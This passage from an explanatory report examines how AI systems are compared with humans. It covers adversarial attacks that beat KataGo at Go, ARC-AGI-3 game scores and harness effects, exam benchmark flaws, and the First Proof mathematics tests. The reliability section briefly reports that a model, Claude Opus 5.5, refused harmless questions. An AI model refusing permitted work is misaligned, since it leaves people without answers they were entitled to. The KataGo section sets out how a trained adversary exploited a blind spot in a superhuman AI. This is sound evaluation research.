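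Wang and colleagues then attacked the corrected program and found a much deeper weakness. The second adversary lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it before KataGo responds to the danger. It won all 1,048 games when the corrected program played without search, and 95.7% of games when the program made 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of games against the original program at ten million visits per move. Human experts learned the method and consistently beat several superhuman Go programs with it, without a computer's help.

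KataGo's developers tried to correct the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games from such positions, 0.08% in December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the fix by training new adversaries, which beat KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. One of them used a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. This adversary beat the 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits per move, though it did less well than the ring attack when KataGo searched more deeply. A human expert could also reproduce the new attacks.

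These versions of KataGo would therefore beat any professional who played a normal game of Go, but they could lose to a much weaker player who had studied their faults. A claim that an AI is better than every human should specify whether the humans may prepare for that particular system. Kasparov had little chance to prepare for Deep Blue in 1997 because IBM would not give him records of the computer's recent games, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his.

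Despite these attacks, KataGo plays Go far above human level on average. The attacks require access to a copy of the program, or knowledge from someone who had it, and few opponents outside a laboratory have either. But the result matters for any job in which people have a reason to look for a system's weak points, such as detecting fraud. KataGo's high average performance did not protect it against a rare kind of position, even though it had trained entirely by playing against an opponent that was trying to win.

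### Games that come without instructions

AlphaZero began with the rules of chess, but in most new situations people have to work out the rules as they go. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, tests this ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, launched it in March 2026.

Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what these actions do or how to win. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.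 They published 25 games as examples and kept another 110 private, which have different and harder mechanics.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, and thinking between actions is free. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each completed level:

**level score = (human actions / AI actions)²**, up to a maximum of 1.15

The human figure is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed that level. A system that needs twice as many actions scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. If a system matches the human figure on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

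This method makes the usual form of self-play useless, because the system starts without a simulator and every experiment in the game uses actions that count against it.

#### How well people do

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each game. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game and received about $130 a session plus $5 for each game they solved. Among the 25 public games, all ten players finished the easiest, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. Across all the published results, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A typical person would therefore fail to finish many of the games, and a model that finishes all of them has done better than most of the people tested.

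The foundation originally compared models with the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median player because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could ruin a good player's score. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but a score of 100% now means that a model matched a typical successful player, which is little evidence of how it compares with the best one.

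#### How well models do

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May 2026. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Several other recent models score above 96%.

Much of the difference between models' scores comes from the harness, particularly from what it lets a model remember. Under the foundation's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. A second harness, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of these two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one public game, no leading model had got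 past the first level under the standard harness. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels, as 8 of 11 human players had.

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's results of December 4. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, between 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large for two months.

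The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and the adapter gives a model roughly the same advantage without telling it anything about the games. By contrast, a harness designed around particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game in early tests, but left it at 0% on another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares how many actions the model and the human players used. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games, and says it was wrong. The capped score does not reflect most of this lead. The published comparison is with the median, so it does not show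 whether Astra would beat the best person on each level.

Astra invented a compact notation for a game's objects and rules and for its own plans. In a further test that let it write and run programs, its method was closer to AlphaZero's. The game's designers had withheld the simulator for a maze with guards, so Astra wrote its own to predict how the guards would move, checked the predictions against what happened and used the simulator to search for a route. The human players had no such tools, so that test measures the model and its software together.

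Astra compares less well with people on cost. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. This gap is unlikely to last. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition using a freely available model and a single graphics card for nine hours. The system tries short sequences of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Frieder designed it specifically for the competition, so it is better evidence about cost than about general ability.

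### Other games and longer practice

Evidence about general language models in other games is much thinner. Specialised programs beat leading poker professionals in 2017 and 2019, but they could only play poker. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests testing models on long runs of a game, such as the card game Magic: The Gathering, because people get good at a game by playing it many times. In May 2026 it described the evidence on whether models can improve this way as patchy and, so far, negative. Models have advanced a great deal since then, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, but an ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person only about eight minutes to finish, and learning the rules of such a small game is different from getting steadily better at a complicated one over several months.

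Another collection, AI GameStore, scores each game so that the median human gets 100, as *VISTA* (2026) explains. This makes it easier to compare games with very different scoring systems, but like ARC-AGI-3, AI GameStore uses a typical player as the standard rather than a champion.

### What carries over to other work

Machines can beat every human at chess and Go by a wide margin, even though people once considered these games a high point of human thought. These results show very little about work that has no simulator. AlphaZero had to train separately for each game, and its chess network could not play Go. To learn to run a hospital this way, it would need millions of practice runs in a simulated hospital that responded to every decision as a real one would. Programming contests are closer to chess because a computer can run and test each program.

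The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken this objection but do not remove it. The leading models played unfamiliar games well without millions of practice rounds in each one, so their ability must have come from something more general than AlphaZero's. It is harder to tell how general, because developers could have trained their models on many similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. It noticed that Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' colours by the correct code numbers, although nobody had given it the code. The private games are meant to differ from the public ones for this reason, but no outsider can rule out such preparation.

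Even the private games have fixed mechanics and a definite way to win, because a designer put them there. A player who is stuck can be sure that a solution exists and will know when they have reached it. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that its tasks will require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

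## Scores on school and professional exams

Like a level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, an exam question is designed to have a solution. Exams cover far more subjects than games do and cost little to mark, so developers have long used them to report progress. Models have repeatedly gone from near chance to near full marks on an exam, and each time researchers have written a harder one.

### From school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam

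GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems. MMLU, published a year earlier, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, estimates that experts would get about 90% right if each answered only in their own field.

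Professional exams drew more public attention. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 did much better than guessing on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam but could not yet pass it. Three months later, OpenAI released GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, around the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th.

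GPQA, from 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer with a search engine. Specialists in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, asks for complete written proofs. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental system had solved five of that year's six problems, for 35 points out of 42. That score was the threshold for a gold medal, which about 11% of the contestants won. The Olympiad's own judges marked Google DeepMind's answers by the same criteria as the students', while OpenAI had former medallists mark its answers. Epoch AI recommends marking by the official judges as a model for other fields, because those judges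 had decades of practice at comparing proofs. A few students got full marks, so neither system outperformed the best human.

In January 2025, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, an attempt to write the hardest exam possible. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts in 50 countries contributed questions in over 100 subjects and competed for $500,000 in prizes. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and its top level is called Tier 4.

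| Exam | Early result | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | About 33% (a specially trained GPT-3, 2021) | Above 95% since 2024 |
| MMLU | 44% (GPT-3, 2020) | Above 90% |
| GPQA | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | Close to full marks on its best questions |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Under 10% (2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (January 2025) | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
| HLE-Diamond, a refined version of it | – | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |

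The FrontierMath figure comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model. The score on the original Last Exam comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. In September 2026 the company dropped GPQA Diamond, the subset of GPQA with the most reliable questions, from its overall index because leading models no longer differed much on it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists a harder version of MMLU and the original Last Exam as legacy tests too.

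HLE-Diamond still separates the leading models. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% and GPT-6 Astra at 64%. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The exam has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. Much of what these models still miss is therefore recall of obscure facts without a search engine, which few people would want to do either.

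### What full marks leave open

Suppose a model answers all 50 questions on an exam correctly. It might still make mistakes on similar questions, because 50 is a small sample. If its true error rate is p, and errors on different questions are independent, its chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^50. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

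**(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058**

A model that answers all 50 questions on an exam correctly could still be wrong on nearly 6% of similar questions, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. A model that misses one question in 50 on average would get a perfect score on about 36% of such exams. A perfect score on 500 questions would lower the upper limit to about 0.6%.

The calculation holds only if the 50 questions are a random sample from a well-defined pool. Such samples are rare. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks included any randomly chosen questions, and only 16.0% came with a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty.

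Even with perfect sampling, the bound applies only to questions of the same kind as those on the exam. Someone who gets full marks in arithmetic could still have any error rate in calculus. Adding more questions of the same difficulty would not extend the bound to harder ones, and an exam cannot include questions its writers can't answer, because nobody could mark them.

The ceiling is less obvious on Humanity's Last Exam because no individual could come close to a perfect score. Nobody is an expert in 100 subjects, so the best models almost certainly outscore every person alive. But someone wrote each question and knew the answer. A model could get every question right and still be no better at Roman history than the historian who wrote the history questions. A high score shows superhuman breadth, which is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that the model surpasses the best experts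 in any one subject.

Coarse grading further limits how well an exam can distinguish top performers. GPT-4 got a 5, the highest possible grade, on AP Biology, an American school exam. OpenAI placed this at only the 85th percentile because 15% of the students also got a 5. The exam could not show whether GPT-4 was better or worse than any of those students.

### Wrong answer keys and hand-picked questions

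Some exam questions have the wrong official answer. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked several thousand MMLU questions and estimated that about 6.5% contained an error. More than half of the virology questions they checked had one. If the official answers are wrong on 6% of an exam, a solver who is always right will score about 94%, and a model that scores 97% must have given some of the same wrong answers.

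Harder exams have more of these errors, partly because fewer people can spot them and partly because of how the questions are chosen. Humanity's Last Exam first tested each candidate question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. The models failed on about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have the wrong official answer, and the organisers keep only the questions a model misses. The model solves 90% of the 950 sound questions, so it misses 95. It also answers the other 50 correctly, but the organisers count those answers as misses. They keep 145 questions, and the filter has raised the share with a wrong official answer from 5% to 34%.

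Human review and later corrections remove some of these. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a scheme that rewarded people for finding errors. After it ended in March 2025, the organisers deleted the questions that people had correctly flagged. They also removed questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, if a person confirmed that the answer was easy to find online. Some errors remained. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. The organisers ran their own check and estimated about 18%. The model that scored 68% on HLE-Diamond may therefore have been right on some questions where it was marked wrong, though probably on fewer than in the original exam, because the refinement was meant to improve the questions.

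Easy questions can be faulty too. Kelly and colleagues started *Humanity's First Exam* with 251 groups of related questions that people had found simple. They discarded 115 of the groups after auditing them for ambiguous wording, inconsistent versions and wrong answers.

Choosing questions that models fail also makes the next models look better than they are. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, it will fail about 50 of them. If a researcher makes an exam from those 50, the same model will get about half of them right on a second try, so its score will rise from 0% to about 50% without any improvement in the model. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

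*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) measured the effect in an experiment on a small language model that trained on problems it had set itself. The original exam used questions chosen partly based on the untrained model's answers, and the model seemed to improve after one round of training. On a new exam of 2,340 computer programs, drawn without regard to those answers, its score went from 8.3% to 8.7%, which is indistinguishable from no change. It got better at questions it had previously missed, but much worse at the few it had previously answered correctly. After three rounds its score was 16.7%, so the training did work, but the first exam had shown the improvement too early.

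A similar problem affects comparisons between exams. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of them, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the 40. A model that scored 72% on those and solved the other 30 would score 84% on the full set. Both figures are correct, but the 72% measures performance on the questions that are hardest for models, and readers can easily mistake it for performance in physics as a whole.

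### Percentiles depend on who sat the exam

One of the best-known claims about AI is that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no official source for that figure. The body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and the figure seems to come from a chart of results in Illinois in February 2019.

Most people take the exam in July, and many who take it in February have already failed once. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score on the earlier Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so a score of 298 ranks much higher among February candidates than among July candidates.

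Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against several groups, using the July chart and estimates from national averages.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates in February | About 90th | – | – |
| Illinois candidates in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

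Every row uses the same GPT-4 answers. Among people who went on to qualify as lawyers, GPT-4 was about average overall and poor at essays, the half of the exam closer to legal work. The last two rows are approximate because they are based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with how the essays were marked, which makes the last column even less certain.

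Percentiles can also exaggerate improvement. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compared the two models on a training exam for plastic surgeons. GPT-3.5 got 51% of the questions right, which put it in the 3rd percentile of 1,255 trainee surgeons. GPT-4 got 78%, which put it in the 97th. Most trainees scored between 51% and 78%, so a gain of 27 points overtook nearly all of them. Another 20 points would have raised GPT-4's percentile by at most three.

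GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models would do better against any of these groups. But a high percentile only shows that a model scored higher than most of the people who took the exam. Candidates for a licensing exam are usually near the start of their careers, and the best lawyers and surgeons have no reason to take it again.

### Why the same mark can mean less for a model

Many exam-style benchmarks have doubtful construct validity. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but its score depends only on whether the final number is correct. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of validity.

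Professional exams have weak validity even for people. They work as well as they do partly because people who have the tested abilities tend to have the others that the work requires. Someone who passes the bar exam has usually spent years studying law, and can also remember what a client said last week, notice that a document is missing and ask for it. Examiners don't test these things because nearly every candidate can do them. A model may have learned to answer the exam questions without acquiring these other abilities.

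Martínez gives more specific reasons for doubt. The bar exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions are unlike lawyers' daily work. Human candidates also cannot consult books during the exam, while a model has absorbed so much legal text in training that it is in effect taking an open-book exam.

Humanity's First Exam provides some direct evidence that abilities group differently in models than in people. Kelly and colleagues compared 19 types of simple question and found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy, so the types that people found easiest tended to be hardest for models. The exact figure would probably differ for ordinary tasks, but seeing a model solve the logic puzzles is a poor reason to assume it can count the objects in a picture, even though the same assumption would be reasonable for a person.

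The exam format leaves out a large part of most jobs. A bar exam question describes a dispute in a paragraph that contains every fact the candidate needs. A practising lawyer may start with thousands of emails and an angry client, and has to work out which facts matter, what the client really wants and whether to go to court. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks.

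Exam candidates also know that each question has an answer they can find in the time allowed. A student who has covered three pages with algebra can conclude there must be a shorter way. A mathematician working on an open problem does not know whether the statement is true, whether current methods can settle it, or whether another month of work would be wasted. Even the Olympiad, which requires full proofs, has the same limitation, because its problems are meant for teenagers to solve in a few hours.

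Small design choices also affect what an exam score shows. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problem writers pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones. Similarly, most reasoning exams have been text-only. In an informal test that Epoch AI described in May 2026, staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

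### Rewritten questions and leaked answers

Testing a model on a new exam of the same kind can show whether it memorised the original. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new arithmetic problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were better at reproducing the text of GSM8K questions tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorised those questions. But the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets, so memorisation explained little of their success.

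A second type of experiment keeps the question and changes its details. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse when the numbers changed. They did far worse when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to problems, with accuracy falling by up to 65%. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones.

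Those models are now old. Today's leading models still make such mistakes, but rarely. In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one GSM8K question wrong. People get it wrong too, because it reads like a trick question.

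Developers can also search the training data for the exam. They usually look for strings of text that appear in both, and OpenAI checked for overlap when it tested GPT-4 on standard benchmarks. Such searches miss paraphrased or translated questions. *The Frontier Must Grow* reports a small example from its fresh exam. One program contained exactly the same set of symbols as a program in the training data, but in a different arrangement, so the text-matching rule did not exclude it. Outsiders usually cannot check at all, because companies keep their training data secret. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out that nobody can independently verify the claim that GPT-4 had not seen the bar exam questions.

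Keeping questions or answers private is a better safeguard. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests that do this, although HLE-Diamond is public. Humanity's Last Exam has a separate private set to detect models that have overfit to the public one. First Proof uses research questions whose authors had not published their solutions. The 2025 Olympiad had similar protection because its problems were new that week.

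Contamination is a good reason to distrust a particular score on an old public exam, but it doesn't explain the general rise in scores well, because models have also improved on new and private questions. When a model does well on new questions of the same kind, the remaining doubts are about the exam's format and score ceiling, which keeping the questions secret can't resolve.

### One right answer or sixteen in a row

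An exam normally gives one mark for one attempt. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of being right four times in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. For sixteen tries, it is about 61%.

Humanity's First Exam provides real figures to compare with these. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers from each model to every question, with no search engine or other tools, and used the answers to estimate how often several tries would all succeed. They grouped the questions into families of four. Questions in the same family share the same logic but differ in names, order or pictures.

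| Measure, average of the five best models | If errors were independent | Estimated from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 97% | 97% |
| Four tries at the same question | 89% | 95.5% |
| Four tries at each of four versions | 61% | 85.8% |

The models tend to fail the same questions each time, so they are more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent. Extra tries therefore hardly helped GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, which was right 97.8% of the time on one try and had a 97.9% chance of getting at least one right answer in four tries.

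Changing the question slightly made much more difference. Among the twelve best models, failing one version was only a weak sign that a model would fail the other three. In most of the families where a model made any mistakes, it made them all on a single version. Different models also failed the same version. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The models made only 11 mistakes on the other three versions combined. A single exam question can therefore make a model look either incapable or perfect at a skill, depending on which version the examiner wrote.

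Models with similar scores near full marks can also differ greatly in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points below it (63.0% against 92.4%) when all sixteen tries had to succeed. Some of that gap came from refusals to answer harmless questions, but counting every refusal and other non-answer as correct would raise Opus 5.5 only to 67.4%.

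A model's reliability depends on how long it reasons, but only for some skills. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its sixteen-try score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions. More reasoning helps a model check its arithmetic but does little to correct a misread picture.

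Small error rates matter more in longer work because errors accumulate. If a model did each step of a 50-step job correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, it would complete the job without a mistake about 22% of the time. In a real job, though, a worker can notice a mistake and go back to fix it. Epoch AI suspects that models will catch many of their own mistakes in longer tasks, even if they get the same question wrong in isolation. An exam with one attempt per question cannot test whether they do.

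### What exam scores do predict

Exam scores are still useful, and they reflect more than a model's ability to answer one exam's particular questions, because models that score well on one exam tend to score well on others. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the scores of dozens of language models on standard benchmarks and found that a single common factor accounted for about 80% of the variation. This is why Epoch AI can combine many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of models together.

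Much of that correlation comes from comparing weak models with strong ones. A model with more training data and computing power does better at almost everything, just as tall people are generally better at basketball. Height predicts much less among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. The leading models are likewise all strong, and their rankings change from test to test. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Six different models lead at least one of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, but scored only 37% on HLE-Diamond.

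It is also unclear how well the common factor extends to paid work. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined economic benchmarks for leading models and found that two validity checks disagreed, one based on the structure of the scores and the other on prediction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

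The Olympiad is a better argument for exams. Contest problems are short, solvable and unlike research, but someone who treated the contest result in July 2025 as an early sign of research ability would have made a better forecast than someone who dismissed it as irrelevant. About fourteen months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

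That is one case, in a field where people and computers can check a proof. The systems that solved research problems were also newer and more powerful than those tested on the Olympiad, so the exam result did not show that the 2025 systems could already do research. It is reasonable to expect models with rising exam scores to do harder things in the same field soon, but much less so in fields where work cannot be marked as clearly. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, which helped make Humanity's Last Exam, writes that high accuracy on the test would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently.

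## Research questions whose answers were kept unpublished

Researchers often solve a problem months before they publish the solution, and some solutions are never published. Such problems make good test questions. Test organisers ask specialists for questions from their recent work, keep the solutions private and give the questions to the AI systems. Experts or a program then check the systems' answers.

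This design removes two faults of ordinary exams. A model cannot have memorised an unpublished answer, and it cannot pick one from a list because it must produce a whole proof or a value that is very hard to guess. But a person has already solved every question, and the system receives the problem in a convenient form. *First Proof* (2026), which launched the best-known series of these tests, describes them as covering only the final and best-specified stage of mathematical research, when the question and the framework are already in place.

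### First Proof, from February to October 2026

In February, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own work online, along with encrypted answers. They had proved each one in at most five pages. Anyone had a week to try the problems with any AI system. The problems were lemmas, minor theorems that help to prove larger ones, of the kind a mathematician might give to a talented graduate student. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the organisers found that public models wrote confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

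OpenAI spent the week working on the problems, using unreleased models and feedback from human experts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI first said six of its proofs were probably right, then lowered the figure to at least five. The rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas, but participants ran their own tests, so the organisers could not verify how much help each system had or compare costs. Mathematicians discussed the proofs online, but nobody graded them formally.

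The organisers ran the second batch themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The human proofs could now be up to eight pages long. Contributors first tried their problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the ten that went into the test. Four systems then had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, and the other three were harnesses built at universities.

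Thirty specialists refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only revisions minor enough that the referee would trust another mathematician to make them unsupervised. Because some answers were borderline, Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best harness, ProofCouncil, answered six or seven questions correctly and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro four or five. The organisers' later comparison implies seven and five.

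How long people had taken to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. The geometer Larry Guth had spent about two weeks on his problem, using a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Another problem, about a randomly disturbed equation, had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, but one system solved it by a new route that impressed the referees.

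An unpublished answer can still closely resemble published work, as in a problem from Richard Schwartz. In 2025 Schwartz published a proof of how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band, a question open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he reformulated the problem so that a solver could not simply quote the published theorem. Three systems solved it by adapting the published argument. One followed parts of that argument line by line, down to the labels T, B, D and H, without citing it. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who did not might need years. The three solutions are therefore good evidence that models can adapt a known argument to a new problem, but weak evidence that they could have devised the original argument.

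Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had only a partial answer to one problem, which left room to go beyond their result. In the problem, shareholders own different numbers of shares, and each independently votes yes with probability p. The question is for which values of p the yes voters have at least a probability p of holding at least a fraction p of the shares, however the shares are divided. Milojević and Sudakov suspected that this holds whenever p is at most 1/3, but could prove it only when p is at most 10^(−46). ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k, for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family seems to be new. ProofCouncil missed the link to a known conjecture on which the human proof rests, so each side proved cases that the other had not.

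#### The October results

In the third batch, human proofs could be up to twelve pages long. First Proof (2026) reports that 30 reviewers met in October to grade five systems, which had again worked for up to 24 hours without human input.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
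| Grading | Informal discussion | Expert referees | Expert referees |
| ProofCouncil | – | 7 of 10, for about $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's public model alone | – | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
| Open-weight entrant | – | – | 0 of 10, for about $2,000 |

GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for about $5 each. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra and several other models, solved two more, but each extra solution cost over $900. Together, the five systems solved all ten problems.

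*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the remaining scores. MerLean, a harness also built on Astra, solved four problems, and Anthropic's Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. A harness can therefore do worse than the model inside it, although chance can greatly affect the score from a single run on ten problems.

The organisers also introduced negative marks, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no answer. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a right one scores 1, a system can expect to gain from submitting a proof only if it is more likely right than wrong. Siege withheld five answers and submitted five, of which three were correct, a lower share than Astra achieved by answering every question. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, notes that this scoring makes the burden of reading incorrect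 proofs part of the evaluation. That burden is considerable because a wrong proof can take an expert as long to read as a right one.

The open-weight entrant used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. All of its submissions contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The test covered only one model in one harness, so the results may understate what open-weight models could do. First Proof plans to test open-weight models separately in January 2027 to learn how they fail.

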